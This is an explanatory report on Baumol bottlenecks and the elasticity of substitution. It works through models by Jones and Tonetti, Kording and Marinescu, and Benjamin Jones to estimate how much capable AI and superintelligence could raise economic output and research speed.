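# Baumol bottlenecks and the value of extra machine intelligence

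## What the bottleneck argument claims

Proponents of the bottleneck argument in the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that experiments, capital, energy, regulation and the pace at which people adopt new tools limit what AI can achieve, however intelligent it becomes. Some also conclude that a machine far more intelligent than any human would add little to what merely capable machines already offer. Critics reply that such a machine would find ways round the limits, or remove them. The economic theory behind the dispute is nearly sixty years old and was first applied to schoolteachers, musicians and the budgets of American cities.

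### Baumol's two sectors

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol wanted to explain why American city governments kept running short of money even under reforming mayors who looked for waste. He sorted economic activities into two kinds. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so firms can cut those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and audiences would not welcome a performance that took less. Most of what a city provides, such as schools, police and hospitals, is of this second kind.

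Baumol's model has one stagnant sector and one progressive sector. The stagnant sector produces aL₁ and the progressive sector produces bL₂eʳᵗ, where L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers in each and a and b are constants. Output per worker therefore grows at the rate r in the progressive sector and stays constant in the stagnant one. Because workers can change jobs, wages in both sectors rise in step with productivity in the progressive sector. The cost of making a unit of the progressive good therefore stays the same, while the cost of a unit of the stagnant good rises at the rate r indefinitely. If buyers cut back on the stagnant good as it becomes more expensive, its production dwindles and it becomes a luxury, as hand-worked furniture did. If they insist on having the two goods in constant proportion, workers have to move steadily into the stagnant sector, and the growth rate of the whole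 economy falls to r/(1 + Keʳᵗ), where K depends on that proportion. This rate approaches zero over time.

The following example takes its two goods, houses and computer code, from a blog post on the subject by Coey (2025). Suppose that 100 workers can each build one house or write one program a year, and that people want exactly one program per house. Fifty workers go to each trade, and the economy produces 50 pairs a year. If productivity in programming then rises tenfold, about 91 workers must build houses and about 9 write code to keep the numbers equal, and the economy produces about 91 pairs. A tenfold improvement in half the economy has raised total output to 1.82 times its starting level, and the share of workers in housebuilding, the stagnant sector, has gone from 50% to 91%. Another tenfold improvement in programming raises output to only 1.98 times its starting level. Even if code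 took no labour or time to write, output could not more than double, because 100 workers can build at most 100 houses.

When some activities become far more productive, the activities that lag behind take up a growing share of costs and hold back overall growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They treated AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation and warned that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

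Baumol accepted that technology could raise productivity even in the stagnant sector. He pointed out that the jet airliner had raised the productivity of a professor flying from New York to California to give a lecture, and that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. The second example is an early form of the modern reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that technology can provide a substitute for work it can't speed up, as recordings did for the live quintet.

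### Bottlenecks, substitution and levels of AI

A bottleneck, or weak link, is an input or task that production needs and that other inputs cannot replace, however plentiful they are. Houses are the bottleneck in the example. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) restates a stricter definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo, under which a task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without bound unless either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without bound.

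Whether a slow task becomes a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one task or input can replace another. When σ is 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like the houses and the code. When σ is above 1, buyers shift their spending towards whatever has become cheap, and a slow task matters less and less. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce ones limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build their growth model on this last case in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In the extreme case, with a finite list of equally weighted tasks and an infinite supply of all but one, total output equals the output of the remaining task. The same reasoning applies to the inputs of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers human labour, computing power and data, and treats the risk of a bottleneck as dependent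 on how strongly they complement one another.

AI can affect such an economy by raising the automation share, which is the fraction of tasks that machines perform, or by raising machine productivity, which is how well and how cheaply machines do the tasks they already perform. In the example, a machine that builds houses would raise the automation share and do far more good than machines that program better, which would raise machine productivity.

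In this report, capable sub-superhuman AI means AI that does most skilled cognitive work about as well as human professionals, without clearly surpassing the best of them across the board. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines superintelligence more strictly, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. Under its definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match a median human on most cognitive tasks, and a system at expert level across the board would fall somewhere between the two. Capable sub-superhuman AI is closest to that middle level.

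The systems of late 2026 are hard to classify as superintelligent or not, because they exceed experts in some fields and trail them in others. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and a run that found, checked and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, yet they judge current models not general enough to count even as AGI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices extremely fast while people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The economics writer Noah Smith, by contrast, declared on his blog Noahpinion in 2026 that superintelligence, or whatever one wants to call it, had certainly arrived. He noted in the same post that long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier. Because the classification is unclear,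 anyone who asks what superintelligence adds has to specify the tasks.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the discussion a more useful vocabulary by asking about the marginal return to intelligence. Economists have long talked about the marginal return to labour, land or capital, meaning the extra output that one more unit brings when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains very little from more pilots. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more people or machines achieve, and how soon, when more intelligence is applied to a problem and all else stays fixed.

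Amodei asked what would happen with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies, and working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. By the definitions above, that is well past capable sub-superhuman AI. He rejected two extreme views of what it would do. The first is that intelligence would build on itself and solve every scientific and engineering problem within days or seconds. He answered that nobody can build hardware or run biological experiments that fast. The second is that real-world data and social factors already limit the pace of progress, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He found this equally implausible, since he could think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would speed up drastically. He credited Tyler Cowen and Matthew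 Yglesias with raising this concern seriously, but doubted that either fully held the view.

Between the extremes Amodei placed five factors that limit intelligence or complement it. He called the list a guess.

1. Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last. A large project may therefore have an irreducible latency, the calendar time that an experiment or a construction project takes however well people plan it.
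2. Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors of measurement compound exponentially, so a vast increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
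4. Constraints from humans. Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that already work. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum of energy.

Only the fourth of these looks much like Baumol's stagnant sector, where people want human labour for its own sake or insist on human procedures. The difference affects how much intelligence can help. A machine cannot replace a horn player for an audience that wants a live one, but researchers run mouse experiments only for the knowledge they provide, and would drop them for anything that provided the same knowledge sooner.

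Amodei made a similar point about time. Constraints that are hard in the short run may soften later if AI develops laboratory methods that replace animal studies, builds the missing accelerator, or helps improve the clinical trial system. He expected other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and AI to find more and more ways around them, except for physical laws, which are absolute. His forecast that AI might defeat most diseases within five to ten years rests on this expectation. In a footnote, he added that AI would probably build still more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. So a writer can expect enormous gains from AI and still expect rather modest gains from making it more intelligent.

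### Slowing, capping and adding little

People who appeal to bottlenecks may mean that bottlenecks slow the gains from AI, cap them, or make the step from capable AI to superintelligence worth little. Writers often fail to distinguish these claims, but evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The mildest claim is that bottlenecks slow the gains from machine intelligence, though those gains can still eventually become very large. Jones argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. In the faster of the two scenarios that Jones and Tonetti simulate, the economy reaches explosive growth (growth about ten times faster than in today's frontier economies, or growth whose rate keeps rising), but only late, after machines have taken over the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists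 talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously each takes these links.

A cap on output requires a stronger premise, that at least one essential task never improves by much. The limit of 2 in the houses-and-code example holds only because builders stay as productive as before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states that rapid progress in some tasks cannot sustain growth while other essential tasks still lag. That is why Aghion and colleagues tie explosive growth to full automation. Coey adds two cautions. The first is that innovation changes substitutability, and a larger gap between two sectors makes it more profitable to invent a substitute for the slow one. The second is that measured growth can fall to zero even in a society that has become vastly richer, because the abundant good gets so cheap that it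 hardly counts in the statistics. This second caution applies only if the goods are at least partly substitutable. If houses and code must be used one-to-one, nobody ends up more than twice as well off, because extra code is useless without a house to go with it.

The claim of small added value compares two kinds of machine. It is the claim that a discussion of superintelligence most needs and most often leaves unargued. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, describes a camp that expects much more advanced AI but also expects the practical value of more intelligence to reach a limit. Francis Fukuyama comes close to this position in Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, where he argues that a shortage of cognitive ability is not what constrains economic growth today.

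Smith distinguishes the bottleneck argument from another argument that reaches the same conclusion without relying on bottlenecks. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly spherical, further polishing makes little difference. He also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. Smith still expects large gains from machines that people can copy at will and that can absorb the unwritten know-how of a factory floor. Those gains do not require a machine to outthink a gifted human, so capable AI could presumably achieve many of them. AI would then be very valuable, but superintelligence would not be worth much more than capable AI.

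In the houses and code example, suppose capable AI makes programmers ten times as productive and superintelligence makes them a hundred times as productive. Capable AI then raises output to 1.82 times its original level, and superintelligence raises it to 1.98 times, about 9% more. Now suppose superintelligence also finds a way to double builders' productivity, which capable AI could not do. Output reaches 3.92 times its original level, more than double what capable AI achieved. The cost disease is equally severe in both cases, which differ only in whether the extra intelligence reaches the slow sector.

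Delay can raise the value of superintelligence in the same way. If capable AI would need forty years to clear an obstacle and superintelligence would need ten, the obstacle slows both but is also the main reason to want superintelligence.

Anyone weighing a limit on superintelligence, such as the international ban proposed in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), needs to know what benefits it would give up. If capable AI already delivers nearly all of the benefit, stopping there gives up little. But if only superintelligence can loosen the bottlenecks, people could wait decades for cures and wealth they might otherwise have had.

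## How much output rises when some tasks become free

In the example of houses and code, people wanted exactly one program per house, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, was zero. Real firms and households can substitute one thing for another to some extent. Jones and Tonetti allow for this and ask how much more an economy would produce if machines could do some of its tasks in unlimited amounts. The gain is always finite when σ is below 1, but whether it is small depends heavily on how far below 1 σ is.

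### The formula

They start from a standard production function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the quantity of task i, and αᵢ is a weight for the task's importance. The original uses an integral over a continuum of tasks, but the logic is the same. Firms give each task to machines or workers, whichever is cheaper, so a machine can completely replace a worker within a task even though one task cannot fully replace another.

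With σ below 1, the exponent on Yᵢ is negative, so a scarce task adds a large term to the sum, which lowers total output. As the supply of a task becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero, and the task can't raise total output any further.

The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to picture, because tasks then combine like stretches of road in a journey. Suppose a driver spends a third of her travelling time on the motorway. Even if she could cross that stretch instantly, each trip would still take two thirds as long as before, so a better motorway would let her make at most one and a half trips in the time one used to take.

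To get the general result, Jones and Tonetti split the tasks into those that become free and those that stay as they are. In competitive markets, a group's share of total cost equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. Call the cost share of the first group s. When its tasks become unlimited, its part of the sum falls to zero, and the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Raising that to the outer power, σ/(σ−1), gives the factor by which output grows:

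(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If the tasks that become free have a small cost share s, output rises by a proportion of roughly s × σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, this gain equals s. At σ = 1, making even one task free makes output infinite.

### Software, cognitive work and nearly everything

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of US GDP, and then to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour earns around two thirds of GDP, and they assume half of this goes to cognitive work, so s is one third. They also consider an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks and people keep the last 5%.

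| σ | Software free (s = 2%) | Cognitive work free (s = 1/3) | 95% free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 times | 1.14 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.009 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.38 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. (For cognitive work at that value, the paper gives 1.18, but the arithmetic comes to 1.19.) An economy growing at 2% a year, as the American one has for a century and a half, takes about nine years to grow by 19%. On these assumptions, unlimited free cognitive labour would raise output as much as about nine years of ordinary growth, and making 95% of the economy free would raise it as much as about 65 years. The formula uses shares of cost, but Jones and Tonetti describe a share of tasks, so the gain in the last column would be smaller if the 5% of tasks that people keep are expensive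 ones.

Software is such a small part of the economy that the gain in output stays small at every σ in the table. For cognitive work, the gain rises from 14% to 238% as σ goes from 0.25 to 0.75. At σ = 0.9, which is still low enough for bottlenecks, output would rise 38-fold. Someone who finds nine years of growth absurdly low for a free and unlimited supply of office workers can keep the weak-link model and assume a higher σ.

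Jones's figures show that two sets of assumptions can produce the same number. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports the essay's estimate that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19%. The essay counts cognitive labour as 50% of economic inputs, while the working paper puts it at a third of GDP. With s at one half, the formula gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to Jones and Tonetti's model. At σ = 0.3, the same half share would raise GDP by 35%.

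The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. Each remaining task keeps only the workers it had before, so the people whose tasks machines take over produce nothing afterwards. In the example of houses and code, where σ is zero, the formula would give no gain. Output there nearly doubled only because programmers became builders. Suppose instead that the displaced cognitive workers all move into the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there. If the two groups earned the same wage and each received a third of GDP, the labour in those tasks doubles. With capital unchanged, output then rises by 48% at σ = 0.3 and doubles at σ = 0.5. Not all displaced workers could do the remaining tasks that well, so the actual gain at σ = 0.3 is presumably between 19% and 48%.

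### How soon better machines stop helping

The same production function also gives the gain from a finite improvement, which is more realistic than free and unlimited cognitive work. If machines produce A times as much of the tasks with cost share s and the rest of the economy stays the same, total output rises by a factor of (1 − s + sA^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

If cognitive work is again a third of GDP and σ = 0.5, a tenfold improvement in its productivity multiplies output by 1.43, a hundredfold improvement by 1.49, and an infinite one by 1.5. Going from tenfold to a hundredfold therefore adds less than 5% to output. At σ = 0.3 the same step adds only about 0.1%, because the tenfold improvement has already brought nearly all of the 19% maximum gain. At σ = 0.75 the step adds 38%, with output multiplied by 1.80 for a tenfold improvement, 2.48 for a hundredfold one, and 3.38 for an infinite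 one.

Widening the set of tasks has a much larger effect at low σ. At σ = 0.3, if machines made two thirds of the economy free instead of one third, output would reach 1.6 times its original level, about 35% above the 1.19 times reached with one third. As with houses and code, superintelligence is worth much more than capable AI only if it can do tasks that capable AI can't.

### Estimates of the elasticity

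Economists cannot measure σ between tasks because nobody publishes statistics on the quantity and price of every task, so they estimate the elasticity between capital and labour instead. Jones and Tonetti show that the two elasticities would be equal if machines always did the same set of tasks. In practice, when machines get cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are. An estimate for capital and labour is therefore an upper bound on σ.

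The estimates they cite come from different methods. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) pooled the published literature, studied how method and publication bias affect the results, and argued for a mean of 0.3. In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) used micro data and estimated values between 0.5 and 0.7. In *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity*, Alwyn Young (2025) fitted a production function with capital, labour and intermediate goods to US industry data and found 0.4 to 0.5.

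All of these estimates of σ are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti write that the large literature on the subject almost always agrees. But the estimates still allow a wide range of gains in output. In the cognitive case, output rises by 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 158% if it is 0.7. Since each estimate is only an upper bound, the evidence favours the lower part of the range but doesn't show where in it σ lies.

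In *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, Jerbashian separated information and communication technology (ICT) and intellectual property from traditional capital in a panel of European countries. He found that traditional capital complements labour, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, while ICT and intellectual property together substitute for labour, with an elasticity above 1. AI is more like software and patents than lathes and warehouses, so the result for ICT and intellectual property may be more relevant.

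It does not prove that σ between tasks exceeds 1. Computers could readily replace labour by taking over one task after another, while the tasks remained poor substitutes for one another. But an upper bound above 1 no longer rules out a σ above 1, and Jones and Tonetti's argument for a low σ rests on estimates that lump all capital together.

### The computing precedent

Economists also point to computing as a historical case much like AI. Jones observes that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. He attributes this to the weak links that computers did not remove.

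The example can be made more formal by looking at computing's share of spending. Spending on a product is its price times its quantity. If σ is below 1, buyers respond to a halved price by using less than twice as much, so the product's share of total spending falls. The share rises if σ is above 1. Jones and Tonetti find that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. They regard this as just what one would expect if the elasticity were below 1.

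Computing's share of income has fallen since 2000, as expected if σ is below 1, but it remains more than two-thirds of its peak. If σ were 0.3 and computers had been used for a fixed set of tasks, a thousandfold drop in the price of computing would have cut the share to less than a hundredth of its starting level. The share also rose in the 1990s, while computers were getting cheaper. Either σ is much closer to 1 or computers came to be used for new tasks, and the income share alone is not enough to tell which.

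Jones and Tonetti's accounting of past growth relies on the second explanation. They calculate what would have happened if machines had improved as quickly as they did since 1950 but had never taken over another task. American private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not account for) by 2023, because the tasks that people still did would have limited the gains from better machines. With σ at 0.1, the figure is 57%.

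These numbers are calculated from an assumed value of σ, so they aren't evidence for it. They also depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to list tasks and judge which ones machines performed in each decade. If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool reported, the estimated lead of machines over people in yearly productivity growth drops from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1. Still, the exercise gives a consistent account of how a 100-million-fold improvement could coexist with 2% growth, and anyone who expects AI to break the pattern needs to explain what computers lacked. The usual answer is generality: AI can move into new tasks much faster than earlier software did. Generality would raise s, the share of the economy that becomes cheap, but wouldn't change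 σ.

### An intelligence sector and a physical sector

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model the bottleneck with two sectors instead of a long list of tasks. Kording, who works on AI, and Marinescu, an economist, hoped to turn a dispute about outcomes into one about parameters. Their intelligence sector covers everything people can do without being physically present, and their physical sector covers the rest. Surgery and live courtroom advocacy take a lot of thinking, but they count as physical because somebody has to be there. The intelligence sector is still large, since 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

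Each sector combines labour with its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between the two. Total output combines physical output, P, and intelligence output, I, in a production function with constant elasticity, like the one for tasks. When the elasticity is below 1 and I grows without limit, total output approaches a ceiling that is a fixed multiple of P, so only more physical output can raise the ceiling. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

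They give everyday examples. AI could write better teaching materials, but a teacher still has to deliver them in a room where children can learn, and school districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse. A smarter controller can reduce scrap in a car plant until the mechanical limits of the line prevent further reductions. As far as they know, no recipe dramatically increases how much people enjoy food.

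If the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, wages eventually level off even when AI grows quickly. In a simulation where the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout automation and level off some time after AI has replaced every worker in the intelligence sector. If the sectors are substitutes, wages can grow without limit after that point, even with physical production fixed. On this reading, economists who expect a mild effect from AI are treating the sectors as complements, and technologists who expect a singularity are treating them as substitutes.

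Kording and Marinescu borrow their elasticity from the estimate for capital and labour in manufacturing. It is a reasonable stand-in, but nobody measured it for intelligence and physical output, and the saturation result follows from it almost directly. They also give more general evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and among the very highest earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises. This evidence is weak, because pay depends on much besides what a person produces, and differences among humans may be a poor guide to machines that work faster than any human and run in thousands of copies.

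For superintelligence, the model's most important assumption is that intelligence is one input into production, alongside machines and labour, and does not improve the physical sector's technology. A smarter system can run the car plant perfectly, but it never designs a better one. If it could raise physical productivity by 50%, the ceiling on output would also rise by 50%. The saturation result therefore describes what more intelligence achieves with today's physical methods, but most people who expect a lot from superintelligence expect it to change those methods.

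### Past data, new methods and new goods

Critics of these models doubt that past estimates of σ apply to a world with advanced AI. Economists estimated σ from modest changes in wages, prices and capital, and it need not stay the same when those changes become extreme. Growiec and Mućk (2015) derived production functions in which σ varies with, for example, capital per worker, and fitted them to post-war US data. Coey raises a related objection to Jones and Tonetti's model. They calibrate it on more than forty years of data, and some of the parameters they treat as fundamental features of the economy may no longer hold after the last few years of AI progress.

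The economists reply that computing was a major change, as were electric light, the internal combustion engine and antibiotics, and that all of them arrived during a century and a half of steady 2% growth. That is fair, but computers never earned much more than 4% of business income, so their history shows what happens when a small part of the economy becomes extremely cheap. There is no precedent for a third of all costs going to zero within a few decades, and σ could turn out higher or lower if that happened.

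A second complaint is that the list of tasks never changes. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new tasks, but point out that this would not obviously help, because when every task is essential, each new one is another possible weak link. They prefer to treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for instance, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Each new procedure does the same task more cheaply, so it enters the model as higher productivity. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent entirely new goods, and report that it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

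This deals with the complaint about the list. It also means that the static formula excludes what the critics expect. By holding the remaining tasks unchanged, it assumes that nobody invents a better procedure for any of them, even though they have become the most expensive part of the economy. Jones and Tonetti do let new ideas improve every task in their simulations of growth over time, but Coey notes that a single stock of ideas serves all tasks, whereas in practice a lot of money would go into the bottlenecks specifically. He adds that capital may help people with the slow tasks without replacing them. The model leaves this out because it treats workers and machines as alternatives within each task. Coey concedes that listing such extensions is much easier than building a model that contains them.

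Bayesian Investor takes the point about procedures furthest. Jones and Tonetti say people will probably keep some jobs for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, because robots will by then do general labour as well as a typical human. He argues that the elasticity will no longer matter after that.

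The forecast extends a trend in cognitive benchmarks to physical work, which is a doubtful step. Its conclusion is also too strong, because robots need energy, materials and land, and if σ is low, a shortage of any of these would limit output as much as slow human labour does. Conversable Economist makes this point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. Bayesian Investor himself expects energy to be one of the constraints after 2030. But society can build more power stations much faster than it can raise more electricians.

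The third objection is that people can switch to substitutes. Recordings replaced live music for most purposes, and Coey expects inventors to find more substitutes of this kind as the gap in cost widens. Kording and Marinescu accept this logic, writing that if technology keeps turning physical tasks into virtual ones, the sectors become more substitutable over time and the ceiling on returns to intelligence no longer holds.

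An economist can answer that the data already include the effects of recordings, films and telephones. The 2% growth rate and the estimates of σ come from a period when people invented many substitutes for slow activities, so AI would have to produce substitutes faster than past inventors did to change these figures. It might do so, but the size of the change would depend partly on how much people would still spend on goods they value only because a human made them, which nobody knows.

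GDP would also leave out some of the benefit from new goods. Coey gives the example of artificial lighting, where William Nordhaus found huge gains in welfare that hardly appear in the growth statistics. Medicine could be a far larger case. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based research might give the average person now alive several more decades of healthy life, and that such gains could matter more than anything AI does for economic growth.

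## Research: the quality of AI against the share of tasks it does

Many of the largest hopes for AI, such as longer lives, depend on research, which has its own bottlenecks. A team that wants a new cancer drug has to identify a mutation, work out what the affected protein does, find a compound that interferes with it, and test that compound in cells, animals and people. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far faster than people can determine them, but that is only one step, and the team still has to complete the others.

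Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models such projects, separating the quality of machines from the range of tasks they do. (He and Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, both co-wrote Aghion, Jones and Jones.) He wanted to quantify what Amodei had called the marginal return to intelligence.

### A research budget divided among tasks

The model describes a laboratory, a firm or a public institute with a fixed budget and something it wants to improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells or the survival of patients with heart disease. Call the level of that outcome Z. Its rate of improvement, Ż, is

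Ż = ζZ^φ (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is how much of research task j the team gets done, and ζ and φ are constants. The bracket works like Jones and Tonetti's production function for the whole economy, and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1, the value Benjamin Jones uses most, gives σ = 0.5.

People can do all the tasks, and machines can do a fraction γ of them, called the automation share. Machines include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. A team uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets at least as much done per dollar as a researcher would. M is the average productivity of machines over the tasks they do, with extra weight on the tasks they do worst.

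The last number in the model is s, the share of the budget that goes to machines. Labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones takes s to be one third. In his main examples, machines do half of the tasks. If they do so for a third of the money, then σ = 0.5 implies that they get four times as much done per dollar at their tasks as people would.

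### Better machines at the same tasks

Suppose that machines get better at what they already do and take over nothing new. A 1% rise in M then speeds up progress by s%, which is a third of a percent. Larger improvements bring less than that in proportion, because the better machines get, the smaller their share of the budget becomes. If M rises without limit, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

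If s is one third and σ is 0.5, this equals 1.5 squared, or 2.25. Infinitely good machines would make research a little more than twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks.

Even 2.25 is a generous estimate, because it assumes that every research machine, including telescopes and centrifuges, becomes infinitely good, and because the third of spending that does not go to labour pays for buildings, materials and electricity as well as machines. Jones therefore runs a second case, in which AI does half of the machine tasks and the rest of the equipment stays as it is. Infinitely good AI then speeds up research by a factor of 1.44.

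The economy-wide formula of Jones and Tonetti gives only 1.5 for the same s and σ because it holds the other tasks fixed, which leaves out the gain from moving the freed budget to them. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million a year on machines and $2 million on researchers. Once the machine tasks cost nothing, the same researchers get 1.5 times as much done, as in the economy-wide formula. The laboratory can also spend the freed $1 million on 50% more researchers, which multiplies output by another 1.5, for a total gain of 2.25 times. In general, moving the freed budget to the remaining tasks multiplies the gain by 1/(1−s).

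A single laboratory can count on that second factor because it can hire at the going wage, but a whole field may not be able to. Jones takes wages as given because research is only about 3% of the economy. That assumption is reasonable for electricity or office space, but training 50% more immunologists would take years. If the number of researchers can't rise, the gain falls back to 1.5.

### Taking over tasks from people

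If M stays the same and machines take over every task that people still do, progress again speeds up by a factor of 2.25. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence of the numbers Jones chose. The gain comes from extending the fourfold cost advantage to the other half of the tasks. If machines did the same work as researchers for the same money, even full automation would gain nothing.

So neither kind of improvement does very much alone, and the large numbers appear when the two come together. Let λ be the factor by which machine productivity rises and ρ the fraction of today's human tasks that people keep. Written with σ, Jones's general formula for the speed-up is

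(λ^(σ−1) × s(1−ρ(1−γ))/γ + ρ(1−s))^(−1/(1−σ))

The first term is the contribution of machine tasks to the cost of progress, and it shrinks toward zero as λ grows. The second term is the contribution of human tasks, and only a smaller ρ reduces it. The table below uses this formula with s = 1/3, γ = 1/2 and σ = 0.5. Each entry is the factor by which research speeds up.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machine productivity unchanged | Up 10 times | Up 100 times | Without limit |
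|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

Here, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold improvement in machine productivity represents the step from capable AI to much better AI. Where machines have taken over no human tasks, this step speeds up research by 22%. Where they have taken over half, it speeds up research by 64%, and where they have taken over 90%, it more than quadruples the speed. With every task automated, research speeds up in proportion to machine productivity. Extra quality is therefore most valuable where machines already do nearly everything. This is nearly the opposite of the common idea that a field full of human bottlenecks needs a genius most.

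Jones applies the formula to a tenfold speed-up, his threshold for "transformative" AI, which he bases on the industrial revolution's ten- to twentyfold increase in growth rates. At σ = 0.5, AI has to take over more than 53% of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, however good it is. Just above that share, it has to be almost infinitely good. At 60%, a hundredfold improvement is about enough, and at 80%, a tenfold improvement is. Amodei's country of geniuses therefore misses the threshold if more than half of what researchers do has to happen away from a computer.

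That threshold depends heavily on σ. By the same formula, AI would have to automate 70% of human tasks at σ = 0.3, but only 30% at σ = 2/3, the milder case that Jones also plots.

The table rests on two assumptions that favour AI. The first is that machines will have the same average advantage at newly automated tasks as at the old ones, although teams presumably automate the easiest tasks first. The second, again, is that all the equipment improves along with the AI. If half of machine spending instead goes on instruments and materials that do not improve, and infinitely good AI does the other half of the machine tasks and 90% of the human ones, the speed-up is 18-fold instead of 225-fold. Even if AI took over the remaining human tasks, unimproved equipment such as centrifuges would limit the speed-up to 36-fold. Under these conditions, AI would have to do 78% of human tasks to reach a tenfold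 speed-up, instead of about half.

This is why the effect on progress differs so much between fields. Jones expects superintelligence to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experiment.

### Evidence on σ in research

The results depend on σ, and for research Jones can draw on a direct estimate. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) fitted a production function of this form separately to each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The inputs in their data are people, so they estimated how different people's contributions combine in joint work. They found θ below zero, and therefore σ below 1, in every field. In the median field, θ was about −1, which makes σ about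 0.5.

When θ is −1, inputs combine by their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smallest input. If one researcher's contribution rates 4 and a colleague's rates 1, the ordinary average is 2.5 but the harmonic mean is 1.6.

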